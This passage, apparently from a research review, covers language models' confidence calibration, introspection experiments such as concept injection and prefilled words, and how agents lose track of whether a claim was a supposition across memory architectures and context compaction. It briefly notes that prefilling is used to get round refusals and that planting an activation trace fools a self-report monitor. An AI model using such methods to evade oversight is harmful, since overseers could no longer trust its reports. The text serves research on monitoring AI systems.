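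Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Yet the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers tended to favor answering, and components in later layers counteracted them too weakly. A small classifier that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

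This fits the incentive argument fairly well, since training that rewards guessing could produce a network that detects a problem and answers anyway. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether training is the cause.

### Frontier models and long tasks in 2026

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematics. The model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated, and had the model work on the other 87, of which it solved nine.

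| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model was overconfident in every band, so its ECE of 0.513 is the gap between its average forecast (61.7%) and its success rate (10.3%), apart from rounding. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by forecasting 50% every time (0.25) or 10% every time (about 0.09).

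The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. But the AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, especially as one argument settled two related problems and another settled three.

The way the model chose the problems probably made it look more overconfident than it is. Anyone who searches a large field for the problems that seem most solvable will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues also had no version of the model from before reinforcement learning, so their result can't show whether that training caused the overconfidence.

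Overconfidence also appears in practical work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted whether they would succeed at command-line tasks before attempting them. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder benchmark, both models lowered their predictions, but their actual success rates fell by more.

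An agent's confidence in the middle of a long task doesn't predict well how the task will end. Li and colleagues asked their agents to state their confidence as a percentage at every step. The AUROC of these estimates was only 0.60 halfway through the task, and still below 0.70 when the task was 90% complete. One reason is that the agents kept changing their approach, and their confidence in an approach they later dropped was little help in predicting the outcome. In one set of web searches, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes.

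Li and colleagues recommend using the final percentage to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than interrupting the agent midway. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a separate program that estimates the chance of success from the record of the whole run. Either check might come too late if the migration agent had already deleted the old database.

### A hundred answers at 80%

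Suppose better training fixed all of this. The migration agent answers 100 questions about the company's servers, gives each answer a confidence of 80%, and gets 80 right. Half of its answers rest on company documents, some out of date, and half are guesses based on how such servers are usually set up.

| Basis | Answers | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 50 | 80% | 40 |
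| Guesses | 50 | 80% | 40 |

Calibration is perfect overall and within each group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But an operator who sees only the confidence can't tell which answers came from documents, because every answer has the same confidence.

Greater sensitivity wouldn't help. If the agent knew which answers were right and gave them 100% and the others 0%, the operator would have 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, but half of each group would still come from documents and half from guesses. Confidence concerns whether an answer is right, so even perfect scores wouldn't show where it came from. P(True) has this limit built in. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no explicit way of knowing whether they had written an answer themselves or received it from someone else.

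The operator still has reason to care where an answer came from, even when both kinds of answer are equally reliable. If the documents turn out to describe a server the company has replaced, only the 50 answers based on them need rechecking.

An agent's calibration can also get worse later if it forgets where a claim came from. Suppose the agent writes in its notes a guess that has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, and rereads it the next day. If it mistakes the note for an independent source that is also right 80% of the time, it will multiply the odds to 16 to 1 and become 94% confident, even though such guesses will still be right only 80% of the time.

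Training for calibration does encourage a system to keep track of an answer's origin when origin predicts accuracy. If instead 48 of the answers from documents were right but only 32 of the guesses, saying 80% every time would still give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Saying 96% for documents and 64% for guesses would improve the Brier score to 0.134. In the original example, both groups have the same accuracy, so knowing the origin would not improve the score.

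In the experiments with imagined stripes, people's confidence had the same limit. A monitor can instead ask how sure a system is about the source, as in the word-pair test. But the system must then judge the source separately, and the models in that test were mostly poor at this.

### When confidence is a clue to origin

In the modified example, a confidence of 96% would identify every answer that came from a document. In real systems, the confidences of guesses and document-based answers overlap more. The chance that a high-confidence answer came from a document then also depends on how many answers are guesses, just as the agent's estimate that its server was real depended on how many servers were simulated. If most answers are guesses, even a high-confidence one may well be a guess.

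A change in confidence can be more informative than its level. Kadavath and colleagues asked their model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. When they placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall of fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. A monitor could instead remove a document and ask again. If confidence fell sharply, the answer probably depended on the document. If it stayed high, the model may have known the answer from training or been guessing confidently.

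Even then, the test shows only that the answer depended on some text, which may be false or may have come from the system itself. Kadavath and colleagues also added hints to mathematics problems, including wrong solutions that their own 52-billion-parameter model had written. P(IK) was lower with the wrong hints than with correct ones, but the wrong hints still partly misled the model. In the same way, its own note could raise the migration agent's confidence.

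## Whether models can report on their own internal states

If an operator can't tell from the migration agent's confidence where "backup failed" came from, they could ask the agent. Suppose it replies, "I was only exploring a possibility," and this is true. The agent could still have given that answer without any access to its state on the day it wrote the note, because anyone would expect a careful assistant to say it.

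Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions whether or not anything inside them matches. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends on the state it describes, and would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a language model because its developers trained it to say so is accurate, but its report isn't grounded.
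- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and not through its earlier output. An agent that rereads the word "suppose" in its own text and says that it was supposing fails this condition.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own before describing it. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", it may complete the phrase "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything beforehand.

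To show that a model's report is grounded in its internal state, an experimenter has to change that state and leave the text alone. Conversation alone can't establish this, because changing only the words doesn't reveal whether the answer depends on the state or on the words.

### Concept injection

Lindsey did this with a technique called concept injection. To find a direction for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations in one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average for many other words, which leaves roughly what is special to bread:

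v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

During a different task, he added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the injection strength. If a layer had only two activations, and they were (5, 2) for bread and (3, 2) on average, v would be (2, 0). An injection of strength 2 would turn (1, 4) into (5, 4) without changing the text.

In the first experiment, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, which it also had to identify correctly. The order requirement excluded, for example, a reply in which the model said it detected no injected thought, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then remarked that this was odd.

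Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

When Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, the model did not say yes more often, so the vectors do not seem to have simply made it more inclined to say yes. The model also did not seem to claim detections just to talk about the injected concept. It still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

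A monitor this insensitive is of limited use. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports one in five of them, the absence of a report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Positive reports are reliable only if false alarms are rare, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if only one trial in a hundred contained an injection, about 94% of positive reports would be false.

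### Thoughts, text and silent words

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over the words of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models passed both tests at rates well above chance, again with Opus 4 and 4.1 ahead, so the injection had not simply made them misread the text. But removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models perform substantially worse.

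This differs from reality monitoring, despite the resemblance, because the question already specifies which kind of content to report. Lindsey suggests that the model may use one set of components when asked to repeat the line and another when asked for a thought. It would then only have to retrieve the right kind of content, whereas reality monitoring would require it to decide which kind an unlabelled item was.

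Models can also hold a concept without writing it down. When Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums while copying a sentence, its activations resembled the "aquariums" vector more than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as instructing the model to do so. By the final layer the trace had faded, so it had practically no effect on the output. The experiment with citrus fruits in the J-space gave a similar result. A model could produce either result without knowing that it is thinking about anything, as Lindsey acknowledges about his own experiment.

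### "Did you mean to say that?"

Users of some models can write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. People use this to get around refusals, since a model that seems to have agreed already is more likely to continue. Anyone reading the transcript would think the model had written those words.

Lindsey asked models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in their reply with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether they had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. They can't have inferred this from the speaker label, which marked "bread" as their own word.

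A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and working out afresh whether "bread" was a likely response. It could instead compare "bread" with its activations from just before the reply, which already contained a prediction of the reply.

To find out which, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector over the sentence before the reply, without changing any words in the conversation. Opus 4.1 then tended to say that it had meant "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one of the two conversations he shows, the reason was so strange that the model then backed away from it.

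He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and added two controls.

| Injected concept | Where | Effect on how often the model called the word an accident |
|---|---|---|
| The prefilled word | Over the sentence, before the reply | Clearly lower, for injections slightly past the middle layer |
| A random other word | Over the sentence, before the reply | No comparable drop |
| The prefilled word | Over the later question | No comparable drop |

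In the second control, injecting "bread" during the question did not make the model accept the word. Having "bread" active was therefore not enough, and the model seems to have relied on its state before the word appeared.

This experiment comes closer than any other on introspection so far to testing whether a model can answer "did I mean that?". The prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts, and the question is about something the model has apparently just said. The method also resembles how people use traces of mental effort to judge that they made something up. Here the trace would be an earlier prediction that matches the word.

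"Intention" may be too strong a word for what the model checked. An injection over the sentence could have changed how the model interpreted it, making "bread" a reasonable response. The model could then have worked out its answer afresh from that interpretation. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can do that correctly and still associate the sentence with bread. He accepts that the model could be drawing on anything between the raw text and a finished prediction.

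The experiment also shows how to fool such a monitor. After the experimenters planted a trace matching a word Opus 4.1 had not chosen, the model claimed to have chosen it, much as people claim to have seen an imagined object that resembles a real one.

Even a perfect check of this kind would accept the migration agent's suppositions along with its sincere reports, because the agent intends to write both. Recognising one's own writing has the same limit. The check could still catch a line that an attacker had inserted into the agent's reply.

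### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The percentages in the first two rows come from each model's best layer and include only coherent replies.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
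| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant things rather than things related to the concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, they should have made related guesses, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when simply asked to name a word, so its guess of "apple" probably shows only its default answer.

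Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply and its correct ones after about 43. When the injection stopped at the end of the question instead of continuing into the reply, Qwen reported about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially with injections in the later layers. The simplest explanation is that the model detects a disturbance and starts guessing, and that continued injection eventually pushes the right word into its output. If so, naming the concept is not evidence of introspection.

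Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection could make Qwen affirm strange claims. At one setting, it affirmed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported injected thoughts more often than it affirmed either claim. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model, which it had no way to detect.

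### Strength and position

In a much smaller model, a tendency to say yes fully explained the apparent detection of injected thoughts. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how far an injection raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for "yes" relative to "no". A strong injection in the first layer raised it by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when the question was unrelated, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The two shifts were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

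They then set two tasks in which a bias toward answering yes doesn't help. Llama picked the more strongly injected of two sentences up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%) and found the one injected sentence among ten up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). Both abilities depended on injecting in the first few layers and disappeared when the injection was made at about layer 10 or later.

The model's attention may explain part of this. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier words. In a version with five sentences, all 32 heads in the layer just after the injection shifted their attention most towards the correct sentence. A model that simply named whichever sentence its attention shifted towards most would pass the test without representing anything as a thought. Asking "Which sentence is the longest?" under the same injections would help to rule this out.

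People seem to use strength as the cue for faint stripes, and it has the same weakness here. A model that can tell how strong a disturbance is and where it occurs may still be unable to tell whether it came from the text or from inside the model. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singh and colleagues tested something close to this. They found that models which reproduce the detection result can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. If that holds up, these models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell where it came from, as reality monitoring requires.

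### Why models usually say no

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features in its later layers, which they call gates, push the model to answer "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of features in the layers soon after the injection each respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions. Together they suppress the gates, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model answers "yes". When the researchers silenced these earlier features, the main gate's activity roughly doubled. Naming the concept depended mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

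A model's ability to detect thoughts in its own internal state comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Public checkpoints from each stage of another model's training, OLMo 3.1 32B, show that learning to imitate good answers did not help. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, cut OLMo's false alarms to almost zero and left a moderate rate of detection. Training data from any single subject area produced some ability, so the model did not need training on introspection.

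Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that refusal training hides an ability the model already has. But much of the gain could come from a lower criterion, judging by the measures used for people in the striped-pattern experiments. If the original false alarm rate was really 0.1%, d′ would have been about 1.85 before and 1.81 after, so the model would have become readier to say yes without getting better at telling the trials apart. The gain from adding a small trained vector is harder to explain this way, because detection rose by 75 percentage points on new concepts with no false alarms.

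Gemma detected injections less reliably in fiction. When asked to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, it described injections that had not happened. A monitor that relied on self-reports would therefore do worst when the model was telling a story.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a model could detect an injection that had already ended. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could detect the injection only from what it had kept from the earlier text.

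At first, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how earlier states can influence later ones and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. With both prompts, the signal was much stronger in the middle layers and weakened just before the output.

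Other results count against the idea that accurate information helped the model to look inside itself. When a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" was paired with a document of meaningless filler, the average of the model's accuracy with and without an injection was 84%, compared with 70% for the accurate question and document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the accurate document lowered this average from 75% to 38%. Injection also changed answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

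Qwen's activations contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. In its best results, Qwen identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this objection.

### Training a model to detect injections

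In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) tried to train DeepSeek-7B to report on its own internal states. In half of the training examples, he injected a concept at the last token before the reply, and the model learned to name it. In the other half he injected nothing, and the model learned to say so.

Before training, the model succeeded in 1 of 240 trials and raised false alarms in 4 of 60. Afterwards it correctly named 85% of 20 new concepts at the best injection strength, with no false alarms in 60 trials. It reported 95% of injections at every strength, but the share it named correctly fell to 55% as the strength increased. A later version of the work reached 95.5% detection, according to Macar and colleagues, but the training also weakened the model's refusals.

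Poor detection in ordinary models is therefore not a fixed limit. But Fonseca Rivera's training only contrasted an injected vector with no injection. A model could do well by learning to answer "yes" to any foreign activity and to turn vectors into words. Fonseca Rivera does not claim that the trained model became aware of its own states, and did not test it on prefilled words. Training a model to separate suppositions from beliefs would require reliably labeled examples of both, which are much harder to get than injections.

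### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, a patient watches a live reading of her brain activity and learns to predict or change it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this for language models. The experimenter chooses a direction w in the model's activations and computes a reading w·h for each of several sentences, where h is the model's activations on that sentence. The prompt shows each sentence with a label for its reading, such as 1 for high and 0 for low. The model then has to predict the label of a new sentence or shift its own activations to raise the reading.

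Lindsey points out that a model could succeed without consulting its activations. If the direction separates cheerful text from gloomy text, the model can find the pattern in the sentences and use it to label the next one. It might also shift the reading as a side effect of preparing to write something cheerful. According to Hahami and colleagues, success in the original study depended on how interpretable the direction was, as one would expect if models were inferring the pattern from the text.

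Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the method to beliefs. They gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with a false hint, such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York", and let them reason before answering. To see which answer was active at each step, they copied the activations into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". They then checked whether the text that followed mentioned Paris or New York. The dominance of a belief is the share of positions and layers from which it can be recovered:

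dominance = (number of readings that mention the belief) / (tokens × layers)

With 100 tokens and 80 layers, there are 8,000 readings. If Paris appears in 2,000 of them and New York in 1,200, their dominances are 0.25 and 0.15.

A belief's dominance predicted the model's final answer, and amplifying one belief steered the answer as intended in 67% to 85% of cases. In the neurofeedback test, models often predicted the dominance of their own beliefs well above chance. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report a causal check on this ability.

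Dominance measures which answer is active, not what attitude the model takes to it. A model that was pretending New York was the capital might show high dominance for New York throughout. The reasoning text may also reveal which answer is dominant. Song and colleagues, quoted by Lindsey, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. To test this, a second model could try to predict the same labels from the same text. If it did equally well, the first model's success would not count as introspection.

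### What the reports might rest on

The results on injected thoughts fit a general anomaly detector fairly well. The models often detect a disturbance but misidentify it as "apple", and Gemma's circuit responds to many unrelated directions. But such a detector would be a poor guide to what is imagined. Failed backups are ordinary events in database migrations, so the agent's supposition that one had failed would not trigger it. Nor would a plausible hallucination, while a true but surprising log entry might.

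Some of what models say about themselves is a learned habit of speech. This would explain the default "no", the effect of removing refusals, and the large differences between prompts. It can't explain why the same prompt gets different answers with and without an injection, unless the injection merely makes the model say yes, as it did in Llama 3.1 8B. If the migration agent said "I was only supposing" out of habit, it would be just as likely to say it about a false claim it had acted on.

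Access to earlier states would be the most useful of the three. The best evidence for it comes from two findings: the injection in the prefill experiment had to come before the word, and Qwen could detect an injection that had ended. If supposing that the backup had failed produced different activations from believing it, and the agent could consult those activations later, it could in principle report the difference. The experiments so far show that an earlier concept can affect a later report, but none has tested whether an earlier attitude can. The earlier states must also still be available, and an agent that opens its notes the next day has only the text.

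These explanations can all be partly right. Lindsey thinks several narrow mechanisms are more likely than one general ability, partly because the prefill result depended on a different layer from the other results. A model that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another.

### From an injected word to an ordinary supposition

An injected concept may be easier to report than an ordinary thought because it comes from outside the model, has nothing to do with the context, and may be stronger than anything the model produces itself. But models never encounter injections in ordinary training, so they may be better at reporting states that arise naturally. The 20% success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well a model could report its own suppositions.

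An injected concept such as "bread" is also only a topic, not a claim that could be true or false, so a model can't suppose it or believe it. The results are relevant here insofar as they show that activations can influence a report while the text stays the same, but they don't show that a model can report whether it was asserting a claim or entertaining it.

Lindsey suggests extending the method to whole statements, and the prefill experiment could be adapted for this. An experimenter would find a direction that separates supposing from reporting across many unrelated sentences, then fix the model's reply as "The backup failed." They would inject the direction, or its opposite, before the reply and ask whether the model had meant the statement as a fact or a supposition. If the answer followed the injection, and injecting after the reply did not change it, the answer would depend on some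 trace of the model's earlier attitude. If the injection made no difference, the answer would probably depend on the wording alone.

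## What is lost when working memory is overwritten

For the migration agent to report that it was only supposing a backup failure, some trace of that supposition must last until somebody asks. Whether it lasts depends on how the system stores its working memory. Some systems put new content beside the old, and others alter the old content to make room. After new content arrives, either kind of system must still be able to access the state in which it formed the old content.

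### Memory that only grows

Most language models are transformers. For every token it processes, a transformer stores lists of numbers called keys, which work like index entries, and values, which hold the content. To process a new token, it computes a query, q, compares it with all the stored keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ w_i v_i, where w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

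Here k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of a key. A token's key and value can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text adds new keys and values without changing the old ones. When the agent writes "Suppose the backup failed", the value it computes for "failed" can depend on "Suppose". That value is still the same five thousand tokens later, after the agent has read the log. The prefill experiment, in which Claude seemed to consult its state from before a word appeared, relied on this kind of record.

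Copying the words "backup failed" to a file breaks their connection to "suppose". When the agent opens its notes the next day, it computes new keys and values for those words from the text now around them, which doesn't include "suppose".

Even within one context, a model can have the evidence and fail to use it, as most of the models did in the word-pair test. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models tried to solve a number puzzle with a wrong draft in view. When GPT-OSS-20B had explicitly judged the draft wrong, it still did much worse than with no draft, although models from the Nemotron family partly recovered. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers, and the models became more confident after seeing them. *The Illusion of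 Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own past errors made further errors more likely, and that increasing model size didn't fix this.

### A state of fixed size

A recurrent model keeps a state that never grows. With each token it shrinks what is there and adds something new:

S(t) = a·S(t−1) + new content

State-space models and many forms of linear attention, two recent alternatives to the standard transformer, roughly work by multiplying their state by a factor a at each step and then adding new information. Suppose a is 0.99 and the word "suppose" adds an origin mark of strength 1 to the state. If nothing renews the mark, about half of it is left after 69 steps and 0.99^500, or 0.66%, after 500. A later layer could in principle amplify what remains, but it would also amplify the rest of the state and any rounding errors.

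An agent can come to treat a supposition as fact when it repeats the claim without its mark. Fading alone doesn't cause this, because the claim and its mark fade at the same rate. The table assumes that the agent writes "backup failed" every 100 steps but writes "suppose" only once.

| Steps since "suppose" | Strength of "suppose" | Strength of "backup failed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
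| 200 | 0.13 | 1.50 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 1.57 |

After 500 steps the claim is about 240 times as strong as the mark.

Modern recurrent models improve on this with gates, which set the amount of forgetting and writing afresh for each token:

S(t) = a(t)·S(t−1) + b(t)·new content

If the model sets a(t) to 1 for 480 unimportant tokens and 0.99 for the other 20, 82% of the mark remains after all 500 steps. A model can also use different gates for different parts of its state, which might protect a mark while the topic around it changes. However, it has to set each gate when the token arrives, before anyone has asked where a claim came from. The model will learn in training to protect such marks only if they help it predict the text that follows.

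Interference can corrupt a mark even if nothing fades. Linear attention stores each value under its key but adds all the pairs into one table, so claims with similar keys get mixed together. Suppose the mark is −1 for a supposition and +1 for something read in a log. If two such claims have similar keys, looking up the mark of one also returns part of the other's.

| Claim | Key | Label |
|---|---|---|
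| Backup failed | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Disk is full | (0.6, 0.8) | +1 |
| Server is old | (0.6, −0.8) | +1 |

Looking up the first key, (1, 0), multiplies each label by its key's overlap with (1, 0) and adds the results, which gives −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2. The supposition now has a positive label, as if it had come from a log. Keys at right angles wouldn't interfere, but only two such keys fit in two dimensions.

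A fixed-size state can record whether a claim was supposed or observed for only a limited number of claims. There are 2^n possible patterns of labels for n claims, and a state of B bits can distinguish only 2^B of them, so it can't keep every label once n exceeds B. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves a related result, that a state-space model can't copy arbitrary input unless its state grows in proportion to the input's length. A small transformer can copy sequences whose length is exponential in its size.

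This limit probably matters less in practice than it seems to. A real state holds millions of bits, and one bit for each of the agent's suppositions would take up very little of it. It is harder to tell whether training has led the model to use any of those bits to record origin. That can't be determined from a theorem about copying, but it could be tested with the delayed word-pair test. An experimenter would give the test to a recurrent model and a transformer of similar size and training, then lengthen the gap with filler text. If overwriting is the problem, the recurrent model's accuracy about sources should fall faster than the transformer's as the gap grows.

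### Memory that learns as it runs

*Titans* (2025) introduced a design that stores working memory in the parameters of a small network and trains that network while the model is in use. The model's other weights stay fixed. For each new token, the memory network M tries to produce the value v from the key k. The size of its error, ℓ = |M(k) − v|², serves as a measure of surprise, and the update is:

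U(t) = η·U(t−1) − θ·∇ℓ

M(t) = (1 − α)·M(t−1) + U(t)

The gradient ∇ℓ shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error, θ sets the size of the change, and η sets how much of the previous change carries forward. The forgetting gate, α, corresponds to the decay rate in the simpler recurrence. If α stays at 0.01, old parameters shrink by 1% a step, as in the earlier calculation. According to *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning, α and η both depend on the input.

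Surprise is useful for deciding what to store, but it doesn't reliably indicate what is true. An invented backup failure may be more surprising than a routine success in the log, and would then leave the stronger trace. Each update overwrites the memory's earlier parameters, which are lost unless somebody saved a copy. Titans also has ordinary attention over a window of recent text, so the word "suppose" would stay available until it left that window. After that, it would survive only in whatever form the memory network had absorbed it. The details are uncertain because the original paper came without code and, as *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes, left several design choices unclear.

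### Reasoning without words

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of text. In two of them, COCONUT and CODI, the model feeds a hidden state back in as its next input in place of a word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the process as:

h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t), e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

When a transformer converts each thought into its next input and keeps the prompt and all earlier thoughts there too, its memory only grows, and the evidence of how each thought arose remains available. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly over a hidden state, replace that state on each pass.

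Even when the vectors are kept, they are hard to check, since nobody can search them for the word "suppose". Because later computation uses them without checking their content, as *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out, a distorted thought may show up only as a wrong answer.

An outside monitor can learn to spot some of these errors. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) sampled five chains of latent thoughts for each training problem and trained a small classifier to predict whether the answer was right. The classifier did well, and better when it read several steps instead of one. However, it may have partly learned which problems are hard, and it judges whether an answer is correct rather than where a thought came from.

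*Mine or Yours?* comes closest to directly testing whether models can identify a memory's origin. Its models detected an added memory but could hardly distinguish another model's memory from a copy of their own. These were ordinary transformers exchanging memories, so the result might not carry over to a model reading its own latent thoughts. But it does show that even a complete record of vectors may not be enough for a model to identify their source.

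### Drafts that change as they are written

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. Early models such as LLaDA and Dream can't revise a word once they have accepted it, so early mistakes persist and affect the rest of the draft, as *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) explains. Newer methods allow revision. For example, the method in *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) turns a word back into a blank if the model's current probability for it falls below a threshold.

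When a model revises a draft, it can remove signs that a claim began as a supposition, as well as mistakes. For example, a draft might begin "Suppose the backup failed" and then, as the model fills in the rest, treat the failure as a fact. "Suppose" no longer fits, so the model might replace it with "Because". Unless the software saved the earlier drafts, no record remains that the failure was hypothetical.

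Diffusion models have monitors that check their drafts for errors. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) trains the model to find its own error-prone words, and *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) trains a second model to predict where the first will make errors. These monitors learn which words are likely to be mistakes, but a word such as "failed" may be right in a supposition and wrong in a report. The method in *Remask, Don't Replace* separates given text from generated text by never blanking out a word of the prompt, but it does this by position, without requiring any judgment from the model.

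### How the note lost its first word

Agents on long tasks outgrow their context, so the surrounding software has a model summarise the older text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Whatever a summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) observes. The migration agent's supposition might go through two summaries:

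1. Original: "Suppose last night's backup failed. We would then need a fresh copy before switching."
2. First summary: "Possible backup failure; fresh copy needed before switching."
3. Second summary: "Backup failed. Make fresh copy before switching."

Each summary keeps the words most relevant to the next step. As in the recurrent state, this repeats the claim each time without repeating the label that marks it as imagined.

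In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of change in 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped the agent partway, had one of twelve models summarize its history in about a tenth of the length, and let it carry on. The agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. In 57% of the failures that ended early, the summary presented an open hypothesis as settled, compared with 46% of the failures in which the agent ran out of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and people checked only some of them. The count also leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often the error causes a failure.

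One task was to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. The agent had just come across Emmanuel College in Australia, which fitted some of the clues, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. When it kept its full history, the agent moved on and eventually found the right school. But one summary that replaced the history listed Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted a wrong answer two steps later.

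The agent had also been adding "gold rush town" to its searches, although gold was not in the question. In all twelve summaries, the gold rush appeared as part of the task. The agent thus received its own guess back as one of the user's requirements, which is a failure of source monitoring in the strict sense.

Two other studies measured what happens to a claim's qualifications when a model writes it to memory. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes, one of which carried a caveat such as "(unconfirmed)", into 25 words. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested 49 combinations of language model and memory-writing instructions on claims the user had never endorsed. Some of these were the assistant's own suggestions, which a model might wrongly record as the user's decisions.

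| | Kept with its qualification or source | Kept without it | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon | 21% | 28% | 52% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 8.2% | 17.8% | 74.0% |

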